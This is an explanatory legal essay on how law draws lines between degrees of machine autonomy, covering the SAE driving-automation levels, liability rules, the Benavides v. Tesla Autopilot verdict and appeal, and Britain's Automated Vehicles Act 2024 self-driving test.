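# How the law draws lines between degrees of machine autonomy

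## What machine autonomy is and how the law can divide it

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a machine selects and carries out actions without a human choosing, approving or watching each one. It is a legal problem because most rules about accidents, contracts and authorship assume that a person steered the vehicle, agreed to the price or wrote the sentence. When a machine does part of that work, a court must still decide who is liable or who owns the result. It usually has to answer yes or no, although the machine's part can range from trivial to nearly complete.

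A spell-checker, a car that steers itself and software that books holidays have different degrees of autonomy. The spell-checker underlines a word, and the writer accepts or ignores each suggestion. The car holds its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead on a motorway for an hour, while the driver watches the road and can take the wheel at any moment. The booking software is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans several steps and uses tools or services to reach a given goal. Its user asks for three days in Lisbon in May for under 900 euros, and while the user sleeps, the agent searches, compares options, picks a hotel and pays.

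How these rank depends on which dimension of autonomy one looks at, and there are at least five. The first is who sets the goal. The writer, the driver and the traveller all do, though the traveller leaves much more open, since the agent has to decide what counts as a decent hotel. The second is who chooses the means. The writer keeps every choice, the car selects steering angle and speed, and the agent selects nearly everything. The third and fourth are monitoring and the power to intervene, and close monitoring doesn't always bring more time to intervene. The driver has to watch constantly and may have a second or less to correct the car, while nobody watches the agent, yet the traveller may be able to cancel the booking the next morning. The fifth is whether the product can change after sale. The car's maker can send out new steering software overnight, and the agent's developer can replace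 the underlying model, so the product that causes harm may differ from the one the customer bought.

The word "autonomy" adds confusion. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, traces it from the Greek for a city that makes its own laws, through Immanuel Kant's idea of a rational person who sets the moral law for himself, to the looser modern sense of someone who acts on their own desires and values, but none of these senses describes a self-driving car. He argues that people who call an AI system autonomous usually mean that it takes decisions "without further input from a human". The word "further" matters because people have already designed the system and given it a task. The legal question is then how much decision-making people have handed over, and with what safeguards.

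Chesterman also warns against treating autonomy as one problem. Driverless cars mainly raise practical questions about managing risk. Autonomous weapons raise the moral question of whether a machine should make certain decisions at all. When a public authority lets an algorithm decide on someone's rights, the problem is legitimacy, which a more accurate algorithm would not solve. A line that works well for allocating the cost of crashes may therefore be wrong for welfare decisions, even if the two machines are equally autonomous.

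### From a ten-step scale to the SAE levels

Engineers were grading automation long before lawyers needed to. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of people operating remote-controlled arms and sensors on underwater vehicles, introduced a widely copied ten-step scale. At step 1, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. Over the next few steps, the computer lists options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At step 5, it carries out its chosen action if the human approves. At step 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action in time. At step 10, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the human anything.

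The move from step 5 to step 6 has large legal consequences, though it looks small. If the operator has dozed off, the action does not go ahead at step 5 but does at step 6.

Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. One weakness is that a single scale combines several kinds of work. He and others afterwards split automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a designer can automate each to a different degree. A medical scanner might automate the first two almost fully and leave the rest to a doctor. The undersea research had also distinguished sharing control, where human and computer work on the same task at once, from trading it, where one hands the task to the other and may take it back. Much of the difficulty with today's AI agents comes from trading control quickly and without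 a clear record.

The US Department of Transportation published a five-level scale of driving automation for cars in 2013, and the engineering association SAE International followed in 2014 with a six-level scale, numbered 0 to 5. The current text is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It divides driving into steering and speed control, watching the road and responding to it, and the fallback, which means dealing with a failure or with conditions the system cannot handle.

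| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, each doing one | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A human ready to take over | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
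| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human could drive |

On SAE International's scale of driving automation, a car with only adaptive cruise control is at level 1. If the car also steers, it is at level 2, and the driver must still watch the road. At level 3 the human may look away but must take back control within a set time when the car issues a request, called a transition demand. A level 4 system brings the car to a safe stop by itself if nobody responds. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, still uses this vocabulary for Waymo's robotaxis. Even at level 5 a human or a dispatcher picks the destination, because SAE's definition of driving excludes that choice. Researchers have since proposed similar scales for AI agents.

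The step from level 2 to level 3, which Chesterman calls an inflection point, matters most for liability. Below level 3 a human drives with help, while from level 3 up the system drives and the human is at most on call. A legislator who wants a single line might draw it there, and SAE International notes that some American states have defined "autonomous" as roughly level 3 and up. But SAE insists in the same document that its levels are technical rather than legal, and several of their features make them awkward as a legal test.

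The level numbers do not rank systems by capability. Airport shuttles have run on closed tracks at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International says it combined two axes, the division of roles and the range of conditions, into one scale for simplicity. It also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5.

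A more troubling problem for a court is that nobody can measure a feature's level of automation. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment. Under this scheme, a level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over.

The same car can be placed at different levels of automation, depending on whether one looks at the supervision it needs or the product its maker intends. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Police concluded that the safety driver behind the wheel had most likely been watching a video. Chesterman describes the car as in theory level 2, with a driver who behaved as though it were level 3. Under the 2021 text of J3016, however, the car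 was level 4 if Uber designed the system to drive without supervision, even though a safety driver was present during the test.

J3016 handles switching between levels well. Its levels apply to the feature in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway, level 4 while it parks itself and level 0 when its owner takes over. This works because a driver normally engages a feature at a definite moment, which the car can record. But an AI agent may answer a question about hotels and then book one in the same conversation, with no button press to mark the change.

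### Liability and the five ways of drawing a line

A person injured by a machine can seek compensation in a few basic ways. One is to prove negligence, which is a failure to take the care one owed to somebody, resulting in harm. A driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian is negligent. If the pedestrian is instead injured because the car's petrol tank explodes, they can claim against the manufacturer by arguing that the car had a defect, meaning that it was less safe than the law entitles people to expect. In many countries manufacturers are strictly liable for defects, so the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. They must still prove the defect, which for complex software can be as hard as proving carelessness.

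In law, attribution means treating the act of a person or machine as someone else's act, as when an employer answers for an employee. Legislators have made different choices about who answers for a driverless car. Chesterman found that by 2019 Texas had chosen the vehicle's owner and Georgia the person who causes the vehicle to move, while Tennessee had defined the automated driving system itself as the driver.

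None of this settles how a legislator or court should treat differences of degree. There are five main strategies.

A threshold is one line on a scale, with one legal result below it and another above it, like a blood-alcohol limit. Tiers are several bands on a scale, each with its own duties, much as licensing rules are stricter for lorry drivers than for car drivers. Tiers make the legal change at each line smaller, but they create more lines to argue over.

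A presumption is a fact that a court accepts as true once certain other facts are shown, unless the other side disproves it. Speed cameras depend on a presumption because they record a number plate. In Singapore, for example, the authorities may presume that the registered owner was driving unless the owner points to someone else. Burden shifting, which is broader, moves the task of proving a point to the opposing party. A manufacturer might have to prove it was careful, where the victim would normally have to prove it was careless. Both help when the evidence is in the defendant's computers. They determine who loses when the facts can't be established, but not where the line between degrees of autonomy falls.

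The remaining strategy is an autonomy-neutral rule, which assigns responsibility the same way whatever the machine's degree of autonomy. New Zealand's accident scheme compensates injured people regardless of fault, so nobody needs to establish whether a person or a computer was steering. The drawback is that such a rule puts less pressure on whoever built a bad system, unless another rule makes up for it.

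### What a cliff costs

Suppose a machine and its user together cause a loss of 100,000 and, unrealistically, an expert can state the machine's share of control as a percentage. Under a 50% threshold, the maker pays the whole loss if the machine's share is above 50%, and the user pays it if the share is below. Under a proportional rule, the maker pays the machine's percentage of the loss.

At 49% machine control, the maker pays nothing under the threshold rule and 49,000 under the proportional rule. At 51%, it pays 100,000 and 51,000 respectively. An increase of two percentage points in machine control thus raises the maker's payment by 100,000 under the threshold rule and by 2,000 under the proportional rule.

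Now suppose the expert's estimates are spread evenly up to five percentage points either side of the truth. If the true share is 49%, four estimates in ten will be above 50%, and each of those puts the whole 100,000 on the wrong party. The average error is 40,000, compared with 2,500 under the proportional rule. The threshold does better far from the line. At a true share of 20%, the same expert's estimates never lead to the wrong result under the threshold, while the proportional rule is still out by 2,500 on average and still gives both sides a reason to pay for rival experts. A threshold is cheap and accurate for easy cases but very bad for close ones, which are the most likely to reach court.

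In *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021), the legal scholar Adam Kolber calls a legal relationship smooth when a gradual change in the input leads to a gradual change in the output. He calls it bumpy when a gradual change sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one. A small mistake about where a case falls does little damage under a smooth rule but can do enormous damage under a bumpy one. His main examples come from criminal law, where jurors may have to separate manslaughter from murder by the degree of recklessness, usually without knowing what sentence either carries.

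Kolber also points out that nobody can sensibly say which women in a row of a hundred are "tall" without knowing what the answer is for. The same is true of "autonomous". The line for deciding who should carry insurance can differ from the line for deciding who was the author of a work.

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has used both sharp cutoffs and proportional division. Under the old doctrine of contributory negligence, an injured person who was at all at fault recovered nothing. *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* (2007) explains that American courts now mostly divide damages in proportion to fault, but that the method of dividing them is unsettled, with at least two in existence that give radically different results. Many states also kept a cutoff. In one common version, a plaintiff who is 50% responsible recovers half the loss and a plaintiff who is 51% responsible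 recovers nothing. If juries struggle to compare the fault of two people, they will probably not find it easier to compare a person with a program.

Not every rule can change gradually as a machine's autonomy increases. The law can easily divide money, but a regulator's permission to sell a car, legal authorship and the duty to keep someone in the driving seat are all-or-nothing, or nearly so.

Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, expressly separates the distinction between bumpy and smooth laws from the one between rigid and flexible laws. Flexibility belongs to the older debate over rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but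 standards take more work to apply, both for the court and for people trying to work out in advance what is allowed. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour as a separate question.

The two distinctions combine to give four kinds of law. "The maker pays if the machine had more than 50% of control" is a bumpy rule, and "the maker pays if the machine was substantially in control" is a bumpy standard. Both make liability jump at a threshold, but under the standard nobody knows where the threshold is until the judgment. A fixed formula for sharing the loss would be a smooth rule, and an instruction to share it fairly would be a smooth standard. Makers of machines tend to want rules, because they must design the product before any accident happens. But the faster the technology changes, the sooner a rule will describe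 machines that are no longer sold.

### Four questions for any line

These considerations turn into four questions to put to any legal line between degrees of autonomy.

1. Can anyone prove afterwards which side of the line the case fell on? Whether a driver had switched a feature on is a fact that a log can settle. A percentage of control is not, and even a log helps only the party who can get hold of it.

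2. Can people game it? If a manufacturer assigns its own product's level, it can choose the one that leaves the customer responsible. The higher the cliff, the more that choice is worth.

3. Does it survive technical change? The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic provided in 1968 that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver", which was obvious at the time. Software updates can now move a product across a line after sale, and an AI agent can cross one several times in a single task.

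4. Does it put the duty on someone able to prevent the harm? In Tempe the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. Uber had disabled that function while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and had not designed the system to alert the safety driver. People who are not actively driving rarely stay attentive for long, as Chesterman points out, and several carmakers planned to skip level 3 for that reason. A rule that looks only for the human in the seat will always find one, whether or not that person had any real chance of stopping the car.

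## Tesla's driver assistance and the line between helping and driving

Under American law, the person behind the wheel of a car at SAE level 2 is the driver, even while the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself. That person must obey traffic signs and is the first to be held responsible for a crash. From level 3 up, a state such as Tennessee may treat the system as the driver instead. A carmaker can therefore gain a lot by keeping a feature at level 2, because the customer gets a car that handles most of a motorway journey and the company can respond to any crash by pointing out that the customer was driving.

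Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in its lane. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a law professor's commentary, the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash concerned a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Tesla settled another case just before trial, after a man playing a game on his phone died when his car hit a concrete barrier. In both cases the victim was the inattentive driver. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, which a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025, the victims were two people standing beside a parked car.

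### The crash on Card Sound Road

Judge Beth Bloom set out the undisputed facts before trial in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was near the end of a 100-mile drive home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on in a Tesla Model S he had bought earlier that year. On Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane country road, Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) while Autopilot kept steering.

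The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm about them or brake. Autopilot shut itself off and showed a message on the screen 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe and travelling at 62 miles per hour. McGee admitted that a driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds, away.

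McGee had lapsed before. When a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, Autopilot switched itself off, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. A driver could end a strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive, so McGee frequently pulled over, did this, and continued with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded this pattern but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Tesla warned in the owner's manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but let drivers switch it on almost anywhere, including Card Sound Road.

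At the moment of the crash, McGee was controlling the speed and the software was steering. Nobody was watching the road, although that was McGee's job under the SAE scale.

### Why a level 2 car could still have a defect

McGee settled a separate case with the plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides's estate, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial. Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom had thrown out the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. Two strict liability claims remained, for defective design and inadequate warnings.

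Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Both tests depend partly on what is foreseeable, and it is easy to foresee that some drivers will misuse the system by not paying attention because the car is steering.

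The plaintiffs criticized three features of Autopilot's design. It worked on roads it was not meant for, although Cadillac already limited its own system to approved roads. It checked drivers' attention mainly by detecting hands on the wheel, and a strikeout was too easy to reset. It also failed to brake or sound an alarm for obstacles that the car had detected. The plaintiffs added that Tesla had put its most detailed warnings in a hard-to-access electronic manual. Their experts argued that these choices made drivers, including McGee, complacent. One of them, Alan Moore, thought that steps such as locking a driver out of the steering feature for a week after three strikeouts could have prevented the crash.

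In a motion filed after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla said no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" He knew the junction from his commute and knew that stopping was his job. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made, and Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided this collision. Tesla said that more than 70 models offered similar assistance at the time and that only the Cadillac CT-6 restricted where drivers could use it. It also argued that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would brake for things that weren't there too, and might cause rear-end crashes.

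Tesla also relied on the SAE scale. SAE guidance leaves the driver of a level 2 car to decide when and where to use the system, so Tesla argued that it met the industry standard without restricting the system to certain roads. If a court fully accepted that argument, the level a manufacturer gives its own product would decide both who the driver is and whether the design was good enough.

Bloom held that McGee's admission of responsibility did not make him the only person responsible, because an injury can have several legal causes as long as each contributed substantially. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom wrote that a juror might conclude he saw himself as the captain of a ship, responsible for the voyage but able to trust the first mate with the wheel. Under her ruling, Autopilot's level 2 status meant that McGee was the driver,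 but the jury still had to decide whether the car was defective.

Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their expert Mary Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. But the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash. A jury could reason that McGee would have been less likely to look under his seat if he had been steering the car himself at 62 miles per hour.

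The strength of Tesla's point about the accelerator depends partly on how far the driver pressed it. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the driver presses the pedal 20% of the way, and that McGee never pressed it further than that. They disputed whether the car could still have braked for him. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a later crash in Texas, where federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the pedal all the way down and so "overrode" Autopilot. The argument that the human was simply driving is much stronger in that case.

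### From a 33% share to $243 million

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo. Comparative fault, the practice of dividing damages by shares of blame, then reduced Tesla's bill:

$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. That brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

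It isn't clear how much of the $200 million had to do with Autopilot's design. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points to the company's crash history, its habit of overstating what Autopilot could do, and suggestions at trial that it had deleted data from the car. Tesla objected that Bloom had already found it did not destroy evidence in bad faith, and that she ruled the issue irrelevant to punitive damages only after the jury had heard about it. The plaintiffs' lawyers could still argue that the alleged deletion showed Tesla was aware of a defect. When the only detailed record of who was driving is in the manufacturer's computers, how the manufacturer handles that record can influence a jury as much as what the record contains.

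In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

The amount at stake depends largely on how a Florida statute limiting punitive damages to three times compensatory damages is applied. Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla applies it only to the $42.57 million it owes. Its supporters also argue that the US Constitution bars punitive damages from exceeding compensatory damages in this case.

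| Possible result on appeal | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Limit of one times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The court found that Autopilot was state of the art and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it arose at an earlier stage of litigation. The foundation answers that the *Banner* plaintiff had already finished gathering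 evidence. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict amounts to a tax on innovation, because Tesla might have avoided liability by selling the same car without driver assistance. The Chamber adds that any safety feature, even a seat belt, may embolden a reckless user. That comparison seems weak, because a seat belt does none of the driving and gives nobody a reason to stop watching the road. The point about incentives is harder to dismiss. If driver assistance prevents more deaths than it causes, a rule that makes carmakers withdraw it would lead to more deaths. But under the plaintiffs'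 theory, carmakers could keep offering driver assistance if they watched the driver more closely and limited where the system works, as Cadillac was already doing with its own system's location limits.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. According to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (快科技, 2026), a Florida senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor could bring it back.

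### Does dividing the blame soften the line?

If level 2 worked as a hard threshold, Tesla would have paid nothing, since McGee was the driver. Comparative fault instead divided liability by share of blame, with each percentage point worth $1.29 million in compensatory damages. Tesla argued that McGee's share should have been much closer to 100%. If his share had been 90%, Tesla would have owed $12.9 million, so even a large disagreement about blame changes the bill by less than the full loss. Comparative fault therefore softens the threshold for an injured bystander seeking compensation.

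However, it does so only after the jury finds that there was a defect and that it was a substantial cause. Both are yes-or-no questions, and if the answer to either is no, the manufacturer pays nothing.

The punitive award, which makes up 82% of what Tesla owes, is not divided by fault, so the argument over the statutory limit matters beyond this case. If the jury had found Tesla only 1% at fault, the limit on its punitive damages would be $3.87 million under Tesla's reading. Under Bloom's reading it would still be $387 million, so a company found 1% at fault instead of 0% could be exposed to nearly the whole sum.

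Dividing the blame also helps drivers much less than bystanders. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and Marquette Law School notes that in most states a driver with McGee's share of the fault would recover nothing. If McGee had suffered Angulo's $70 million in losses, he would have received $23.1 million under a purely proportional rule, but nothing in a state that bars recovery for anyone more than half responsible. Those states still have a sharp cutoff, at 50% of the blame instead of at level 3.

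The bystanders also risk not being paid the driver's share of the damages. McGee's 67% comes to $86.43 million, which the judgment does not require Tesla to pay. Angulo and the Benavides family have only McGee's settlement, whose size is undisclosed, to put toward that amount, and few drivers have nearly that much money or insurance.

The jury didn't have to explain its 33% figure, which measures blame for the crash, not the machine's degree of control. Another jury with the same evidence could have chosen 20% or 50%.

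### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, did not need a crash to challenge Tesla's marketing. In November 2023 it accused the company of misleading advertising. From May 2021 Tesla had promoted features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website, promising trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat." The cars could not drive themselves then and still cannot, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

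An administrative law judge, who hears cases for a government agency, agreed that the names were misleading and proposed suspending both Tesla's manufacturing licence and its dealer licence for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On February 17, 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped marketing its cars in California as having "Autopilot" and would avoid both suspensions, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

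The DMV required Tesla to change its wording but not its cars, and Autopilot was at level 2 both before and after the case. This fits the claim that marketing can move the practical line between helping and driving while the technical level stays fixed. The Florida case shows more fully how this happens.

Before the crash, Tesla had released a video that opened with the statement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons." Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that within a year or so "having a human intervene will decrease safety." There is no evidence that McGee saw the video or heard Musk, and he said Musk's claims did not affect his decision to buy the car. This would normally be a serious problem for a claim of deception.

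A manufacturer need not warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued against the warning claim that everyone knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom asked the narrower question of whether it was obvious that nobody should rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. The test is what a reasonable person would find obvious, so what McGee himself had heard didn't matter for this claim. Tesla's public statements could be evidence of what the public believed, and she concluded that a jury should decide. She similarly let in Musk's statements about Autopilot in general to help the jury judge what an ordinary consumer would expect of the car, but excluded his predictions about fully self-driving cars. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers used the predictions anyway, and says Musk had publicly cautioned that Autopilot did not respond to stop signs.

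The evidence that the name "Autopilot" confused people is weaker than the rulings might suggest. Cummings admitted she had no study showing this. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. The US road safety regulator concluded that the name encourages drivers to trust the system too much, but only years after this crash.

A third case would have tested how far Tesla could be held liable for its marketing when the victim is the driver. In February 2023 a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine blocking a California highway, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and injuring his brother. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a federal judge allowed fraud claims over the Autopilot name and Musk's statements to proceed in 2025. Tesla settled confidentially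 in September 2026, before a jury could hear them.

Marketing can increase the warnings and safeguards a manufacturer owes, but neither proceeding treated the person in the driver's seat as a passenger. McGee knew he was responsible, and the jury assigned him two thirds of the blame. Advertising has an advantage as evidence over any estimate of the machine's share of control, because it is public and dated. But a company can easily change it. Renaming a feature may reduce legal exposure on future sales without changing the software or the habits of people who already own the car.

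### The moral crumple zone

Tesla's defence that "the driver was driving" seems to fit a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She argues that in both cases the public blamed operators whose machines had left them badly placed to understand what was happening.

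McGee fits this description only in part. He had his foot on the accelerator and, by Tesla's account, a hand on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. He could have stopped the car with ordinary attention, which can't be said of the pilots of flight 447. Tesla's design seems to have weakened his attention rather than his control. Over three months and 23 strikeouts, he had learned that if he ignored the warnings, he only had to spend a few seconds in park.

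The jury departed from the pattern by refusing to put all the blame on the driver. The departure was large in money, since only the manufacturer had to pay punitive damages, but smaller in blame, since the driver still carried twice the manufacturer's share. The victims were also sympathetic and had done nothing wrong. If a driver with the same record as McGee dies at the wheel in one of the many states that bar recovery above half the blame, the crumple zone works much as before, and the driver's family receives nothing from the manufacturer.

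## Britain's single test for a self-driving vehicle

The Miami jury divided the blame for the crash on Card Sound Road six years after it happened. In Great Britain, the Secretary of State for Transport will settle much of the question of blame before a car is on the road, by deciding under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* whether a feature of the vehicle counts as self-driving. If it does, the person in the driving seat isn't responsible for how the car drives while the feature is on. Otherwise, that person is the driver, no matter how much of the steering the car does.

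Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the part that contains the test was not yet in force in June 2026, so no court has applied it. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

### One threshold instead of six levels

A vehicle satisfies the self-driving test on two conditions. Someone must have designed or adapted it so that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and the feature must be capable of making it do so safely and legally. Parliament defined the key words:

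- A vehicle travels *autonomously* if its own equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.
- It travels *safely* if it meets "an acceptably safe standard".
- It travels *legally* if there is an acceptably low risk that it will commit a traffic infraction, meaning something that would be an offence, or bring a penalty charge, if a human were in control.

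McGee's Tesla would fail the test on its first word, because its driver had to watch the road. Of the five dimensions of autonomy, the definition covers who chooses the means and who monitors.

The Secretary of State judges a feature for particular places and conditions, so the same car could pass on a dry motorway and fail in a snowy village. For each feature, the Secretary of State must specify where it may operate, whether it needs someone in the driving seat, and how it is turned on and off. If a car has several features, it must be possible to tell which one was on at any moment.

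A court deciding whether a feature was on must use the definition in the authorisation, and need not work out who was actually driving. AI agents have no comparable feature that switches on and off, which is a difficulty for a recent proposal to copy the Act for them.

### Why the Law Commissions left the SAE levels out

The test comes from *Automated Vehicles* (2022) by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms in England and Wales and in Scotland. An SAE level records what the designer intended, so a regulator can't use it to judge whether a car is safe to leave unsupervised. The Law Commissions also found that even people who worked in the field disagreed about what each level covered. People often thought that only a level 5 car could finish a trip without human help, but a level 4 car can also do so within the conditions it was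 designed for.

The border between levels 3 and 4 also caused trouble. A level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help, but SAE describes this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car might meet that description by stopping in its lane or by making a longer manoeuvre to get out of the way.

The Commissions' main argument for a single line was that "humans either pay attention or they do not". They accepted that automation is technically a continuum, and that a very good assistance system can look much like a self-driving one. But people whose eyes and minds have left the road can do little about an imminent collision, so if the law allows them to look away, it is unfair to blame them for missing a hazard.

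Attention is less binary than that, since drivers drift in and out of it all the time. The argument is still a good reason to draw the line where the duty to watch ends, because the person in the seat has to know whether they have that duty.

Someone with no duty to watch may still have to respond to a transition demand. The Commissions distinguished monitoring from what they called receptivity, using SAE's example of a person who can notice a fire alarm without monitoring it. On this view, the user must respond to the transition demand and to nothing else. Under SAE's level 3, by contrast, the user should also notice an evident failure such as a burst tyre. German law requires a response to "obvious circumstances", and French law requires one to emergency vehicles. The Commissions thought all of these were too demanding, because even attentive drivers often fail to recover from a burst tyre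 and a person listening to loud music may not hear a siren.

### Who answers while the car drives itself

Every authorised car must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for making sure the car continues to pass the test. This may be the carmaker, the software developer or a partnership of the two. It must have a good reputation and enough money.

If the car runs a red light with the feature on, the company does not face prosecution for the driving. The Secretary of State can order it to fix the cause, compensate road users or pay a penalty, and can suspend the car's authorisation. Software has no state of mind, so the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* limits infractions to conduct that would be an offence without proof of one. The sanctions are not automatic. If a car stopped in a box junction, the Commissions wanted the regulator to find out why, rather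 than have the company receive the £130 fine that a human driver gets.

The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge", meaning someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but isn't controlling it. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding, running a red light or dangerous driving. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that the user chooses to leave, and the user loses it by tampering with the equipment to make the feature work where it shouldn't. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. The Commissions also recommended that users be required to be fit to drive and to stay awake.

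Some features, such as those in a robotaxi, will need nobody in the driving seat. A licensed operator oversees these journeys. Its staff don't have to watch the road, but they must deal with problems such as breakdowns and collisions. Anyone who uses a car on the road with no driver, no user-in-charge and no licensed oversight commits an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

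Compensation follows a separate and older rule. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for deaths, injuries and most property damage. Victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car had a defect. The person in the driving seat can also claim. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as a manufacturer whose product was defective.

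A policy may exclude an insured person's own injuries if they result from prohibited software alterations or from failing to install an update that the person should have known was critical to safety. If someone else is injured for the same reason, the insurer must pay but may then reclaim the money from the insured person.

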